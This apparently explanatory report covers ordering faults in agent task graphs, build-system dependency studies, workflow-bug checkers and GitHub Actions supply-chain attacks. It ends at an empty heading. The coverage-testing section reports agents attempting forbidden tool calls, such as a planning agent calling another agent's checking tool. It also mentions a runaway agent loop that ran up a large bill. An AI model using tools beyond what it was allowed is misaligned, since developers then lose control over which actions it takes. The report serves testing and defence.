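An arrow from refund to export would make refund run first. Export would then run from minute 5 to minute 11, while the manager is still deciding, so the job would still take 17 minutes. An arrow from export to refund would also produce the same file every time, but the file would leave out the refund and the job would take 23 minutes. Bernstein's conditions show that the two steps need an order, but the company has to decide which one. A database transaction can stop export from reading a half-written entry, but it doesn't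 determine which step goes first.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary (Temple University, *CIS 307* course notes). For example, two steps that write the same text to the same file break the third condition but do no harm.

The result also depends on how finely the sets divide the shared state. If they name the whole ledger, one customer's refund conflicts with every other customer's export, and the jobs wait for each other needlessly. Naming each customer's entries separately removes those conflicts, but it would miss a real one if every refund also changed a running total that another step reads.

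### A fault that appears only sometimes

Build systems, the programs that turn source code into finished software, provide the longest record of undeclared dependencies. In this Makefile, the files main.c and util.c both include a file called defs.h, but only one rule lists it:

```
program: util.o main.o
	cc -o program util.o main.o
util.o: util.c defs.h
	cc -c util.c
main.o: main.c
	cc -c main.c
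```

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2020) call a dependency "missing" if the build needs it but it isn't declared, as opposed to a redundant dependency, which is declared but which the build doesn't need.

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Make builds everything from scratch | Correct |
| Only defs.h has changed | main.o is out of date, so the program mixes two versions of defs.h |
| defs.h and main.c have both changed | Correct |
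| The build has to generate defs.h first, and Make runs one command at a time | Correct, because util.o comes first in the list |
| The build has to generate defs.h first, and Make runs commands in parallel | Fails if the compiler looks for defs.h before it exists |

An out-of-date build may do no harm. *Build Scripts with Perfect Dependencies* (Spall, Mitchell and Tobin-Hochstadt, 2020) describes a change to a file that all the compiled parts of the text editor Vim indirectly include. No rule for those parts listed the file, so Make recompiled none of them. The resulting program seems to have worked "by luck", but a later change to the same file could break it.

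Most agent runs resemble a parallel build from scratch, so the table's last row is the closest comparison. The out-of-date kind of fault occurs when an agent reuses a saved result, such as a customer record it fetched the day before.

### How common are these faults?

Researchers find missing dependencies by tracing a build, which means recording the files that each process reads and writes. *Detecting Incorrect Build Rules* (Licker and Rice, 2019) presents mkcheck, a tool that traces one full build to work out the actual dependencies. It then modifies each source file in turn, reruns Make or a similar program, and compares the files that changed with those that should have changed.

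They started from about 500 open-source projects, tested those that were easy enough to build, and found problems in about 30, including the Linux kernel, MySQL and Redis. In Redis, changes to 87 of the 545 files they tested led to an incorrect build. Some alarms were false. For instance, the Linux build regenerates a file containing the current time every minute, and mkcheck doesn't treat the clock as an input.

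*A Model for Detecting Faults in Build Specifications* (Sotiropoulos, Chaliasos and colleagues, 2020) presents BuildFS, a tool that needs only one full build per project. It compares the files each task declares with the files it uses, and checks whether tasks that use the same file have a fixed order. The study examined 612 projects that use Make or Gradle, a newer build system for Java and related languages.

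| | Make | Gradle |
|---|---|---|
| Projects examined | 300 | 312 |
| Projects with any fault | 251 | 73 |
| Projects with missing inputs | 249 | 58 |
| Projects with conflicting tasks in no fixed order | 5 | 25 |

The Make projects had 15,740 rules with missing inputs. One mistake can cause many of these, because developers often list files in one place and use that list in many rules. Developers of 47 projects fixed more than 230 of the faults that the researchers reported.

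The last row of the table is the most similar to the conflict between export and refund. In nf-tower, one of the Gradle projects, two tasks wrote a file with the same name. One task packaged the program alone, and the other packaged it with everything it needs to run. If the task that packaged the program alone ran last, its file replaced the complete package.

Such conflicts appeared in only 30 of the 612 projects, but agents' workflows may well have more of them. BuildFS misses a conflict if one task changes a file that existed before the build and another task reads it. Sotiropoulos and colleagues consider this a small gap because builds mostly create new files. Agents, however, often change existing records, such as the ledger, and BuildFS would miss conflicts over them.

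*Detecting Build Dependency Errors in Incremental Builds* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes EChecker, a tool that checks for missing and redundant dependencies fast enough to run after every change. It updates the known dependencies from the lines developers changed, usually without a full build. Over 240 changes to 12 projects, it found 1,635 missing and 663 redundant dependencies, with 32 false alarms. It was typically 16 times as fast as BuildFS.

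### Hiding undeclared files

According to Bazel's *Sandboxing*, the build system Bazel can run each step in a sandbox, a restricted environment whose directory contains only the step's declared inputs. If the rule for main.o doesn't list defs.h, the compiler can't find the file and the first build fails, regardless of timing. The developer can then add the missing arrow. On Linux, sandboxed builds are rarely more than a few percent slower.

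A program in the sandbox can still open a file outside it by using the file's full path. If the operating system lacks the necessary features, as often happens inside a Docker container, Bazel switches to a weaker sandbox unless the developer forbids it. VirtusLab's *5.8.3 macOS Sandboxing Challenges*, part of the consultancy's handbook, therefore advises treating a successful sandboxed build as evidence, not proof, that the declarations are complete.

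Steps in Bazel's sandbox can also use the network by default. A step can therefore fetch data from a remote service without declaring it, as VirtusLab's *3.2.6 Hermeticity Settings* warns, and nobody notices until the service is unavailable. Developers can block network access for all steps except those marked as needing it. BuildStream, another build system, blocks network access from its sandbox and requires developers to specify all remote resources.

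### Recording dependencies during a run

Spall and colleagues' build system, Rattle, has no declared dependencies. The developer lists the commands in an order that works, and Rattle traces the files that each command reads and writes. On later runs, it skips any command whose files haven't changed. It also uses the last trace to guess which commands it can start early and run in parallel.

If a guess leads to a conflict, Rattle starts the build again without guessing. Restarting is usually harmless for a compiler, but an agent that restarted the account closure could pay the refund twice or find that it had already deleted the record.

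Rattle also reports an error if one command reads a file and a later command changes it. If the ledger were a local file, Rattle would report this error for a list that put export before refund, because running export again would give a different result. It would accept the list with refund first.

A trace exists only after a run, so it can't help somebody review a graph that an agent has just written. Rattle has the same problem on a first build, when it has no trace to show what can safely run in parallel. With four workers, Make built Node.js from scratch almost four times as fast. A trace also covers only the branches that the run took. If the agent exports ledger entries only for business accounts, a trace of closing a private customer's account won't show that the export reads the ledger.

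### Remote services and shared databases

These methods work well for local files, but an agent's steps often use remote services.

| Method | Undeclared local file | Undeclared use of a remote record |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox with network access | Usually makes the step fail | Nothing happens |
| Sandbox without network access | Usually makes the step fail | The call fails |
| File tracing | Records the file | Doesn't record which remote record the step used |

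If fetch, export, refund and delete all call remote services, blocking the network would stop the account closure. The developer could mark all four as needing the network, but identical marks wouldn't show that export and refund share a ledger.

Build researchers often avoid the problem by assuming that remote data doesn't change. Licker and Rice assume this for anything a build downloads. Rattle always skips a repeated download with the program curl, because the command reads no local files that matter. That was safe in Spall and colleagues' example because the web address named a version that never changes. If Rattle treated fetch the same way, the agent would work with an old copy of the customer's record.

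Dependencies through a database are also hard to trace. *A model and framework for reliable build systems* (2012) notes that monitoring a file system captures only operations on files, and only at the level of whole files. If a database is a single local file, any two steps that use it appear to conflict when at least one of them writes. If the database runs on a separate server, the server opens the files, so a trace of the agent's steps doesn't include them.

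For such steps, somebody has to state what each tool reads and writes. For the refund tool, they could state that it writes the ledger entries of the customer named in the call. A program could then apply Bernstein's conditions to every unordered pair of steps before the run, even in a newly generated graph, because the tools don't change between graphs. These statements can be incomplete, as Makefiles can. A company could check them against a log of the records each call touches, as BuildFS does for files.

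### Repositories, memory and context that agents share

Suppose two coding agents work on the same repository. One renames a function in one file. The other has already read that file and adds a call to the old name in a second file. Each agent changes only its own file, but the first writes to a file the second has read, which violates Bernstein's conditions. Giving each agent its own copy of the repository keeps them from disturbing each other while they work, but merging the copies still produces the error. The merging software will probably report no conflict, because the changes are in different files. The harness of Joshi and colleagues reduces this risk by favouring one worker for changes to the same files.

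Shared memory can connect steps in the same way. One agent may note that a customer has agreed to the closure, and another may act on the note an hour later, after the customer has changed their mind. In frameworks such as LangGraph, where data passes through a common store, the arrows don't show which step relies on which entry. (If two parallel steps write to the same entry, one of the writes can also get lost.)

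If several steps share one conversation, the context (the text that a model receives with each call) includes everything that earlier steps added. Each step may then depend on any earlier one, so a run of n steps has n(n − 1)/2 possible dependencies, or 190 for 20 steps. A graph with all those arrows would include every dependency within the conversation, but no two steps could run in parallel, and the graph would not show which earlier results each step used.

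### What an agent's trace can show

*GRADE* gives the example of a booking agent that reads a price, reserves a room and confirms the reservation. If the price changes between the first step and the last, the booking can fail although every step ran in the right order. A trace shows this order directly, but the dependencies need further evidence, so *GRADE* labels each one by how it is known:

- **Observed:** the trace shows that the steps used the same resource, such as a file or a database row.
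- **Declared:** extra logging recorded what the steps read and wrote.
- **Inferred:** somebody assumed the dependency, for example that each step used every earlier one.

The tests used six collections of runs, about 3,100 in all, in which agents used tools, wrote code or browsed websites. Depending on the collection, the number of dependencies observed in a typical run was 0.1% to 1.8% of what it would be if each step used every earlier one. The actual number could be higher, because a model can use something from its context without the trace showing it. It could also be lower, because two steps can use the same file without one relying on the other. In one collection, the trace didn't show which earlier database reads a write had used, so the method connected the write to all of them.

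*GRADE* then tested whether the observed dependencies helped to predict which runs had failed. A simple model first made predictions using only counts, such as the numbers of steps and tool calls. Adding measures of the dependency graph improved its predictions on three of the six collections. But the predictions were about as good when each step kept the same number of dependencies and only the earlier steps it depended on were changed. Knowing exactly which results a step relied on therefore made no clear difference, although two of the four graph measures couldn't change in this comparison.

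A reviewer can use such a graph to trace one bad result back to possible causes, but it isn't yet a reliable way to pick out risky runs. No large collection of agent runs records what each step actually relied on, so nobody can say how many of the recovered arrows are correct. The study doesn't compare these arrows with a plan written before the run.

### Results that a step receives but doesn't use

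An arrow can also suggest more influence than there is. *Finding Icebergs in Language-Model Workflows* (Dixon, Nortier and Noguer i Alonso, 2026) describes semantic evidence graphs, whose nodes include documents, claims, checks and a final decision. An arrow in such a graph means that one node's output was available to the next, which may not have used it.

To measure use, they replace a source document with an unrelated passage and see how much less likely the model finds its original answer. For a claim made up of the tokens (words or parts of words) t₁ to tₙ, the reliance on source S compared with the replacement S′ is

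r = (1/n) · Σₖ [log p(tₖ | S) − log p(tₖ | S′)],

where each probability also takes into account the prompt and the preceding tokens. If r is near zero, the model would have written much the same claim without the source.

One study tested 1,467 links between claims and cited sources with five families of models. Reliance on the cited source was typically 4.8 to 8.2 times weaker where human judges had found that it didn't support the claim. But 31% to 38% of the links that the judges accepted also showed weak or unstable reliance. In those cases, the model may have already known the fact or taken it from another source.

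A reviewer could run a similar test on any model call in a task graph. If a company replaced the manager with a model that approves refunds, the data edge from refund to approve would show only that the model receives the amount. The reviewer could change the amount from €20 to €20,000 and see whether the decision changes. If it doesn't, the approval offers little protection against a wrong refund, even though the graph is correct.

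### How a missing arrow hides a risk

Dixon and colleagues also use the arrows to estimate how far an error can spread. Let bᵥ be the largest error that can arise at node v, and give each arrow a number c that limits how strongly an error passes along it. The error in the final result is at most

B = Σᵥ bᵥ · Σ (product of the c values along a path from v to the end),

where the second sum covers every path. Suppose that the refund can be wrong by 0.2 on some scale, and that half of any error in the ledger reaches the exported file. With an arrow from refund to export, the refund adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to the file's possible error. Without the arrow, it adds nothing, so the file looks safer than it is.

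The researchers tested this weakness with 35,000 simulated graphs that contained deliberate faults, such as wrong arrows and missing measurements. In the scenario that combined several faults, a check that assumed the graph was correct wrongly passed 42.2% of the cases, while a version that allowed for errors in the graph wrongly passed none. The simulation was designed to test the calculation under known faults, so the 42.2% figure does not measure how often real graphs are wrong.

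A correct graph can improve decisions considerably. In a test with 1,200 financial cases, a program had to release 540 safe results and hold back 660 unsafe ones.

| Information used for the decision | Safe results released | Unsafe results released |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B's answer alone | 446 | 452 |
| GPT-OSS-20B's error estimates, without the graph | 6 | 1 |
| The same estimates, with the graph | 540 | 8 |
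| Qwen3-8B's error estimates, without the graph | 523 | 520 |
| The same estimates, with the graph | 540 | 0 |

The paired cases differed only in whether the affected part of the workflow was connected to the decision, so the rules without a graph lacked the information to distinguish them. The test therefore measures how much a correct graph helps, not how often real graphs are correct. In the eight unsafe results that got through, the graph had the necessary arrows, but GPT-OSS-20B had confidently reported that there was no fault to pass along them.

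## How many defects in agent workflows are visible in the graph alone?

About a quarter of the workflow bugs that Chen and colleagues collected for their November 2026 study are visible in the graph's steps and arrows alone. To find the rest, a reviewer also has to know how the steps behave and how the engine handles the data they share.

The researchers gathered 861 reports from the public issue trackers of 13 agent frameworks. They excluded reports about configuration, the computing environment or the quality of a model's answers, leaving 783 workflow bugs. In the six frameworks with the most bugs (675 in total), the share visible in the graph's arrows ranged from 16% for Microsoft's Agent Framework to 49% for Haystack, which connects components with typed inputs and outputs.

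From 31 widely discussed reports, Chen and colleagues derived six categories.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Stalled and runaway workflows | Two steps hand control back and forth, and neither has an arrow to the exit |
| Broken data handoffs | A step sends a type of message that no later step accepts |
| Misrouted dispatch | A router sends the run to "researcher_tool_node", but the step is called "researcher_tools" |
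| Corrupted shared state | Two parallel steps write to the same field, and one result is lost |
| Unwired subflows | A workflow contains a smaller workflow but never connects its input |
| Role and interrupt violations | An agent that should only decide who speaks next has tools of its own |

### The loop that cost $47,000

The main example in the first category is a research workflow that ran up a $47,000 bill. In Chen and colleagues' version, an analysis step leads to a verification step, which always leads back to analysis. Their checking program, APSIS, looks for groups of steps that can all reach one another and reports any group that the run can't leave.

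The real incident is less clear. Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* describes four agents with no limit on steps or spending, two of which asked each other for clarification for 11 days. The weekly costs it gives add up to only $25,658. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) repeats the same figures and warns that GetOnStack, the company that told the story, was promoting a product to prevent such failures.

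Neither account includes the original code, and in both accounts the loop came from messages the agents chose to send. If either agent could also have given a final answer, the graph would have had an exit, and a search for loops without exits would have missed this one.

The loop in Chen and colleagues' code would also stop at LangGraph's step limit. The current default is 10,007 super-steps, so each would have to cost about $4.70 for the bill to reach $47,000. Anhaia recommends a limit on model calls, a budget for each conversation and a check for repeated calls with the same input. A reviewer can ask for all three before the run, whether or not the graph has an exit.

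### Adding labels to the graph

APSIS checks a workflow in three steps:

1. A separate module for each framework reads the workflow that the developer's code has built, without running it.
2. The module translates the workflow into a list of facts about its steps, arrows and shared fields. Labels record which inputs are mandatory, what role each step has and how each field combines several writes.
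3. The program compares these facts with 12 patterns and names the step, arrow or field responsible for each match.

For instance, one pattern matches a mandatory input that can only come through an arrow but has no arrow leading to it, so its step can never start. Without the "mandatory" label, a program couldn't distinguish this fault from an optional input that the developer deliberately left empty. The same patterns work for all six frameworks that APSIS supports, and a check takes a median of 0.7 seconds.

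### A lost write, step by step

Suppose that export and refund each write a note for the customer's confirmation message to a shared field called "notes". Export writes "copy saved" and refund writes "€20 refunded". The field has a merge rule, which Chen and colleagues call a reducer. Here the rule is "lastValue", so each new value replaces the old one. APSIS would record these facts:

```
chan(notes)
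reducer(notes, lastValue)
writes(export, notes)
writes(refund, notes)
```

Written out in full, the pattern for a lost write is:

```
fire(c) ⇐ chan(c), reducer(c, lastValue),
          writes(u, c), writes(v, c), u ≠ v,
          ¬reaches(u, v), ¬reaches(v, u)
```

The program reports a field if new values replace old ones and two different steps write to it with no chain of arrows between them in either direction. The export and refund steps meet these conditions for the notes field, so the program reports "notes". The arrows show only that the two steps have no fixed order. If the merge rule kept both notes, the same arrows would be harmless, though the steps would still fail Bernstein's third condition.

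In LangGraph, the faulty version would stop with an error rather than silently lose a note. This happens when several steps write to such a field in the same round, according to LangChain's *INVALID_CONCURRENT_GRAPH_UPDATE*. By then the refund may already have gone out. A note can still be lost silently if the steps run in different rounds. For example, if approve also wrote a note, one round after export, its note would replace the earlier one without an error.

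To keep all the notes, the developer can declare the field as a list to which each write adds:

```python
class State(TypedDict):
    notes: Annotated[list, operator.add]
```

The pattern then no longer matches. Each step must also return its note as a list.

The pattern can raise false alarms. If the manager can refuse the closure, delete and undo might both write the outcome to one field. The pattern as printed would match because no chain of arrows connects them, even though only one of them ever runs.

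A similar pattern matches a step that reads an external store when no chain leads to it from a step that writes to that store. It would find the conflict between export and refund over the ledger if the facts include what each tool reads and writes. As printed, it would also flag fetch and delete, even though fetch is supposed to read the record before delete erases it.

### The test on 135 bugs and their fixes

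Chen and colleagues tested APSIS on 135 buggy workflows, each paired with its fixed version. A perfect checker would warn about every buggy version and no fixed one. They also tested the frameworks' own validators, a version of the code-analysis tool CodeQL they had extended to read workflow graphs, and three language models.

| Checker | Recall | Precision | Fixed workflows wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
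| APSIS | 0.84 | 0.91 | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 54% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 67% |
| CodeQL, extended | 0.17 | 0.74 | 6% |
| Frameworks' own validators | 0.00 | – | 0% |

APSIS found 113 of the 135 bugs and raised 11 false alarms. Using only its structural patterns, it found 67, a recall of 0.50. Labels improved recall most for stalled and runaway workflows, from 0.24 to 0.81, and for corrupted shared state, from 0.31 to 0.81.

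The structural patterns found half the bugs, although only a quarter were structural. The choice of frameworks explains little of this gap, because their individual shares imply that about 29% of the bugs in the test would be structural. Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring, which gave credit for any warning about a buggy workflow, even one from a pattern meant for another kind of bug. The structural patterns also use the types of inputs and outputs, which a plain drawing leaves out. The extended CodeQL, which looked only for faults in the graph's shape, found 17%. A program can therefore find between about a sixth and a half of these bugs "in the graph alone", depending on what the graph records and what counts as finding a bug.

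The validators' score of zero probably makes them look worse than they are. When a validator rejects a workflow with a clear message, the developer usually fixes it and has no reason to file a report. Bugs that validators catch would therefore rarely appear in the collection.

The language models' task was also difficult because the prompt asked for a separate verdict on each of the six categories, giving a model six chances to raise a false alarm on every fixed workflow. If the errors were independent, a false alarm rate of 12% per category would be enough to flag 54% of the fixed workflows. When a model also had to name the right category, recall fell to between 0.39 and 0.44. A reviewer could use these models to suggest places to look, but not to decide which workflows to block.

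Precision also depends on how common bugs are, and half the workflows in the test had one. Suppose only 100 of a company's 1,000 workflows were buggy. At the same error rates, APSIS would find 84 of them and raise about 73 false alarms, so just over half its warnings would be correct. About one in seven of GPT-5.5's warnings would be correct.

### New bugs in public projects

Chen and colleagues then ran APSIS on more than 40 open-source agent projects and found 36 new bugs in 21 repositories. Maintainers fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. This is good evidence that the patterns match faults developers care about. But the study doesn't report how many warnings the maintainers or researchers rejected, so APSIS's precision on these projects is unknown.

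At least half of the 36 bugs involved corrupted shared state. In an example workflow from NVIDIA, parallel copies of one step wrote summaries to a field that accepted only one write per round. Small batches worked, so a quick test could miss the bug. The main lost-write pattern compares two different steps, so APSIS has to treat the copies as separate steps to find this bug.

In another project, an approval could resume the wrong run because the runs stored their identifiers in the same slot. With such a fault, the account-closing job could delete Ben's record when the manager gave approval for Anna. In two other projects, a step that should have waited for all its predecessors ran more than once because several plain arrows led into it.

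### Bugs that leave no mark on the graph

The study counted a defect as a workflow bug only if it left a "static signature", a difference between the faulty workflow and its fix that a program could detect without running either. All 783 bugs were therefore, by definition, visible in a suitably labelled graph. The study separates the bugs that are visible from the arrows alone from those that need labels, but it can't show what share of all agent failures a labelled graph would reveal.

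Many failures have no static signature. A model may misread a clear instruction, a search may return the wrong customers, or a manager may approve a refund without checking the amount. If half of all defects had a static signature, about 12% of all defects would be visible in the arrows, and APSIS would find at most about 42%.

The reports are also a selective sample. Of the 861 gathered, 91% met the definition, so most of the selection probably happened when the researchers collected them. People use a framework's issue tracker mainly for problems they think the framework should solve. A company that forgot to require approval for a deletion would be more likely to fix its own workflow than to file a report.

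The test was also limited to reproducible bugs with a fix that the maintainers had accepted, which favours faults that are easy to isolate. Chen and colleagues don't say whether it included any of the 31 reports they derived the categories from. Even if the test included all 31 and APSIS caught every one, its recall on the other 104 bugs would still be 0.79.

The patterns also miss the kind of fault that led to the wiped production database, where nobody had to confirm the deletion. None of the 12 printed patterns detects a missing approval. The patterns for human steps detect other faults, such as two approvals in a row with no choice between them. In LangGraph, APSIS would warn about the account-closing graph if nothing made the delete step wait for both the export and approve steps. A developer could clear that warning by removing the arrow from approve to delete, but the graph would then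 be far more dangerous because the delete step could run without approval.

A company can add its own pattern in the same language:

```
fire(d) ⇐ attr(d, irreversible), ¬∃h. kind(h, human) ∧ reaches(h, d)
```

This pattern flags an irreversible step if no chain of arrows leads to it from a human step. It would catch the missing arrow if somebody had labelled the delete step as irreversible. It is too weak for a workflow with choices, because another path to the deletion might bypass the person.

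### Proving that the steps fit together

*Lean4Agent*, published in June 2026, describes a method that checks whether each step receives what it needs. Every step has a precondition that must hold before it starts and a postcondition that should hold afterwards. The proof-checking language Lean verifies that the earlier steps' postconditions guarantee each precondition.

Suppose the delete step in the account-closing job requires "the copy is complete" and "the manager agreed". If the postcondition of the approve step were only "the manager answered", the proof would fail, because the answer might be no. Checking the arrows would miss this fault, because the graph has the same arrow from approve to delete whichever postcondition approve has.

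The proof relies on an assumption about the model calls. For a step v and the facts Π that hold before it starts, the assumption is

Π ⊨ pre(v) ⇒ there is a result Π′ of running v on Π such that Π′ ⊨ post(v).

If the precondition holds, a result that meets the postcondition is possible. A model can still produce a result that doesn't meet it, so the proof shows that the plan is consistent but doesn't guarantee that a run will succeed. A later stage of the method checks the contracts against actual runs, using code where possible and a language model for the rest.

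In the experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the contracts from the steps' instructions, though people could write them instead. The researchers found errors in 36 of 1,460 conditions (2.5%), and correcting them changed no verdict on the 12 workflows they examined. However, 34 of the 36 conditions were too permissive, which is more dangerous in a safety check than being too strict. For example, if the contract for delete left out the manager's consent, Lean would accept a workflow that never asked for it.

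To test whether the verdicts predict performance, the researchers compared three workflows that passed with three that failed on each of two benchmarks. Averaged over five models, the passing workflows solved 58.3% of hard programming problems and the failing ones 43.5%. On questions about AI papers, the figures were 36.6% and 27.5%. With so few workflows, some of the difference may be due to chance.

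Repairing individual workflows gave more direct evidence. In one programming workflow, the steps referred to earlier results but didn't have access to the earlier conversation. Giving them access raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 52% to 62%. When GPT-5.5 was asked to judge the programming workflows by reading them, it gave those that failed verification a higher average score than those that passed.

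### Tests that cover the graph

A team can also use the graph to find what its tests have missed. In *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) draw graphs whose nodes are agents and tools. The arrows show which tools each agent may use, which it must not use, and which agents it may hand work to. Each agent and arrow becomes something to test, and coverage is the share of these that at least one test run has exercised.

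They extracted graphs from ten public workflows, mostly demonstrations or research projects. These gave 403 items to test. GPT-4.1 mini wrote customer requests designed to exercise the arrows, with up to five attempts for each, and also ran the agents.

| Type of arrow | Exercised | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An agent may use a tool | 45 of 65 | 69% |
| An agent may hand work to another | 31 of 41 | 76% |
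| An agent must not use a tool | 23 of 248 | 9% |

Each of the 23 cases in the last row is a forbidden call that an agent attempted, so a lower number is better. Dummy tools recorded and refused these calls, so they did no harm. In one workflow for financial research, a request for a complete, verified answer made the planning agent call a checking tool reserved for another agent. Developers can fix the fault that each such request exposes. The other 225 restrictions may still fail under different requests, because the researchers ran the evaluation only once and with a fairly weak model.

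These tests would be useful after a workflow changes. If a developer gave the agent that writes the confirmation letter access to the delete tool, the new arrow would appear as untested, even if every existing test still passed. But full coverage wouldn't show that the steps run in a safe order or give the right results. In one test, a tool returned garbled data and the agent sometimes wrote a plausible answer from it. This counted as a pass because the agent had called the right tool and the run hadn't crashed.

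## Can a reviewed pipeline still run malicious code?

A test can show that an agent calls the right tool, but the tool's code may change after the test. Attackers have exploited this in the pipelines that developers use to build and release software. These pipelines are task graphs that developers can review as text before running them, but they often include steps whose code a third party writes and stores. An attacker who takes over that storage can make an approved pipeline run malicious code without editing the graph.

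### A pipeline written as text

GitHub Actions, the automation service of the code-hosting platform GitHub, runs pipelines that developers describe in text files called workflows. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Fares, Gamage and Baudry, 2026) describes a workflow as a set of jobs, each of which runs its steps on a fresh virtual machine or container. A step either runs a command or calls an action, a reusable piece of automation that may come from someone else's repository.

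Suppose the company with the account-closing agent releases new versions of the agent's software with this workflow, shortened here:

```yaml
jobs:
  test:
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v4
      - run: npm test
  scan:
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v4
      - uses: example-org/scan@v2
  publish:
    needs: [test, scan]
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v4
      - run: npm publish
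```

The "needs" line makes publish depend on test and scan, so by default it waits until both have succeeded. A reviewer can see from this that no version goes out without a test and a security scan. Each "uses" line names an action by its owner, repository and version. GitHub Actions fetches the scan action's code from outside the company's repository when the workflow runs.

*An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (Abrokwah and Ghaleb, 2025) reports that, in a collection of 27,863 workflow files, about 70% or more had only one job. These workflows have no job order to check, and the reviewer's main problem is the code that the "uses" lines refer to.

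The "v2" in the example is a tag, a label that points to a commit (a saved state of the code). As Microsoft explains, anyone with write access to the repository can normally point the tag to a different commit. Authors often do this so that users get bug fixes without editing their workflows. A short tag such as "v1", for example, usually follows the newest compatible release. Houwing (2026), in *What should @v1 mean?*, stresses that the author is responsible for keeping this tag consistent with the releases. A reviewer who approves "v2" therefore approves whatever code the tag points to at the time of each run.

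### tj-actions/changed-files, March 2025

The action tj-actions/changed-files lists the files that a code change affects. On 14 and 15 March 2025, many of its version tags pointed to a single malicious commit, according to OSV's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025), a copy of GitHub's advisory. The tags included v1.0.0 and v44.5.1, so users of very old and recent versions received the same code.

The attack affected over 23,000 repositories. Their owners would have seen nothing unusual in their own files, because the "uses" line they had approved had not changed. The attack wrote secrets, such as passwords and access keys, to the logs of the runs, and anyone could read the logs that were public. The security company StepSecurity discovered the attack when its monitoring flagged an unexpected network connection during a run, which no review of the workflow's text could have revealed.

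The attackers may have got in through an action inside another action. In an alert about the attack, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) describes an earlier attack on reviewdog/action-setup as the potential cause. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traces the connection:

1. Attackers put malicious code into reviewdog/action-setup.
2. Another action, tj-actions/eslint-changed-files, called that action internally.
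3. The pipeline of tj-actions/changed-files ran eslint-changed-files, which exposed the credentials of a bot account.

The attackers could then have used those credentials to move the tags. A reviewer of the pipeline in the third step would have seen eslint-changed-files in the graph, but not the action inside it.

### Trivy, March 2026

Trivy is a widely used scanner that looks for known vulnerabilities in software, so pipelines often use it for a scan job like the one in the example. On 19 March 2026, attackers changed all but one of the version tags of its action so that they no longer pointed to the right code. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, counts 76 of 77 tags changed, while The Hacker News quotes a researcher who counted 75 of 76.

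The attackers created no new release and pushed nothing to a branch, so a user who checked those places would have seen no change. Microsoft adds that the normal scan still ran after the malicious code, and the workflow finished with the expected output. In the example, the scan job would have succeeded and publish would have run in the correct order. Meanwhile, the attackers could have stolen any credentials the scan job could access.

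Trivy's maintainers identified the attack after about three hours, but the action remained dangerous for about 12 hours, according to Docker's *CVE-2026-33634*, which reproduces GitHub's advisory. The attackers had broken in once before, in late February. Aqua Security had replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, which still worked.

Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* points out that the surviving tag, 0.35.0, belonged to an immutable release, whose files and tag nobody can change after publication (GitHub, 2025). But making old releases immutable doesn't stop anyone from publishing a malicious new one, and the attackers also published a malicious new version of the scanner itself. The Eclipse Foundation therefore goes too far when it argues that the attackers would have had nothing useful to do with their credentials if every tag had been immutable.

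### Pinning a step to a commit hash

Users can protect themselves by pinning, which means naming a commit hash instead of a tag. A commit hash is a 40-character string that Git, the version-control software behind GitHub, computes from the code and its history. Any change to the code produces a different hash, so a pinned step gets either the same code as before or no code.

When a team pins a step makes a large difference, as the table shows for an attack like the one on Trivy.

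| How the workflow names the action | Run during the attack | Run after the author restores the tags |
|---|---|---|
| By tag | Malicious code | Good code |
| By a hash chosen before the attack | Good code | Good code |
| By a hash copied from the tag during the attack | Malicious code | Malicious code |

The last row explains why, according to the tj-actions advisory, users of tags didn't need to edit their workflows once the tags were safe again, but anyone who had pinned the malicious commit had to update immediately.

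Pinning is still much safer on average. Suppose a team copies new hashes from the tags once every 30 days, at a random time. Its chance of doing so during the 12 hours when Trivy's tags were malicious is 12 hours out of 720, or about 1.7%. A workflow that runs every hour and uses one of those tags instead of a hash is certain to fetch the malicious code.

Pinning also lets reviewers see updates, because tools such as Dependabot propose new hashes as ordinary code changes. The Eclipse Foundation advises reviewers to investigate any proposal in which the hash changes but the version tag stays the same, because somebody may have moved the tag.

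Few developers pin their actions. Among 382 workflows that Abrokwah and Ghaleb examined by hand, 6.3% pinned at least one action to a hash, and 93.7% used at least one tag. The share that pinned every action can't be higher than 6.3%. The share with at least one hash was 15.8% for Java projects, 7.1% for C++ and 2.7% for Python. Since August 2025, administrators have been able to make GitHub reject any workflow with an unpinned action.

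A pin covers only the action it names. If that action calls another one by tag, as eslint-changed-files did, the second action's code can still change.

### Who wrote the pinned code?

A hash shows that code is unchanged, but not who wrote it. Git stores an author's name with each commit and includes it in the hash, so nobody can alter the name later without changing the hash. But Git doesn't check that the name is true, so whoever creates the commit can enter any name.

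The repository's name in a "uses" line doesn't prove where the code came from either. Anyone can copy a public GitHub project, and the copy, called a fork, shares stored commits with the original. A stranger can therefore add a commit to a fork, and a workflow can refer to that commit by its hash under the original project's name.

The Trivy attackers used such an impostor commit. It appeared to belong to actions/checkout, GitHub's own action for fetching a repository's code, so a reviewer would have seen a trusted owner, a trusted repository and a full hash. *Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* (ramimac.me, 2026) reports that the commit carried the name of a well-known developer who had nothing to do with it. According to Wiz, a cloud security company, this commit and a similar one in Trivy's repository led to the malicious release.

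The Hacker News' *Hackers Found a Way Around GitHub SHA Pinning* (2026), which promotes a security company's webinar, notes that GitHub's pinning rule checks only that the reference is a 40-character hash, not that the commit belongs to the project. It adds that a pinned action can build part of its software from unpinned components during the run.

To rule out an impostor commit, a reviewer has to look up the commit and confirm that it is part of the project's own history. The Eclipse Foundation also suggests checking that the dates of the commit, tag and release are consistent. But it advises teams with dozens of unpinned actions to pin them first and make checking a habit later, because many teams would otherwise never pin them.

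### Lockfiles

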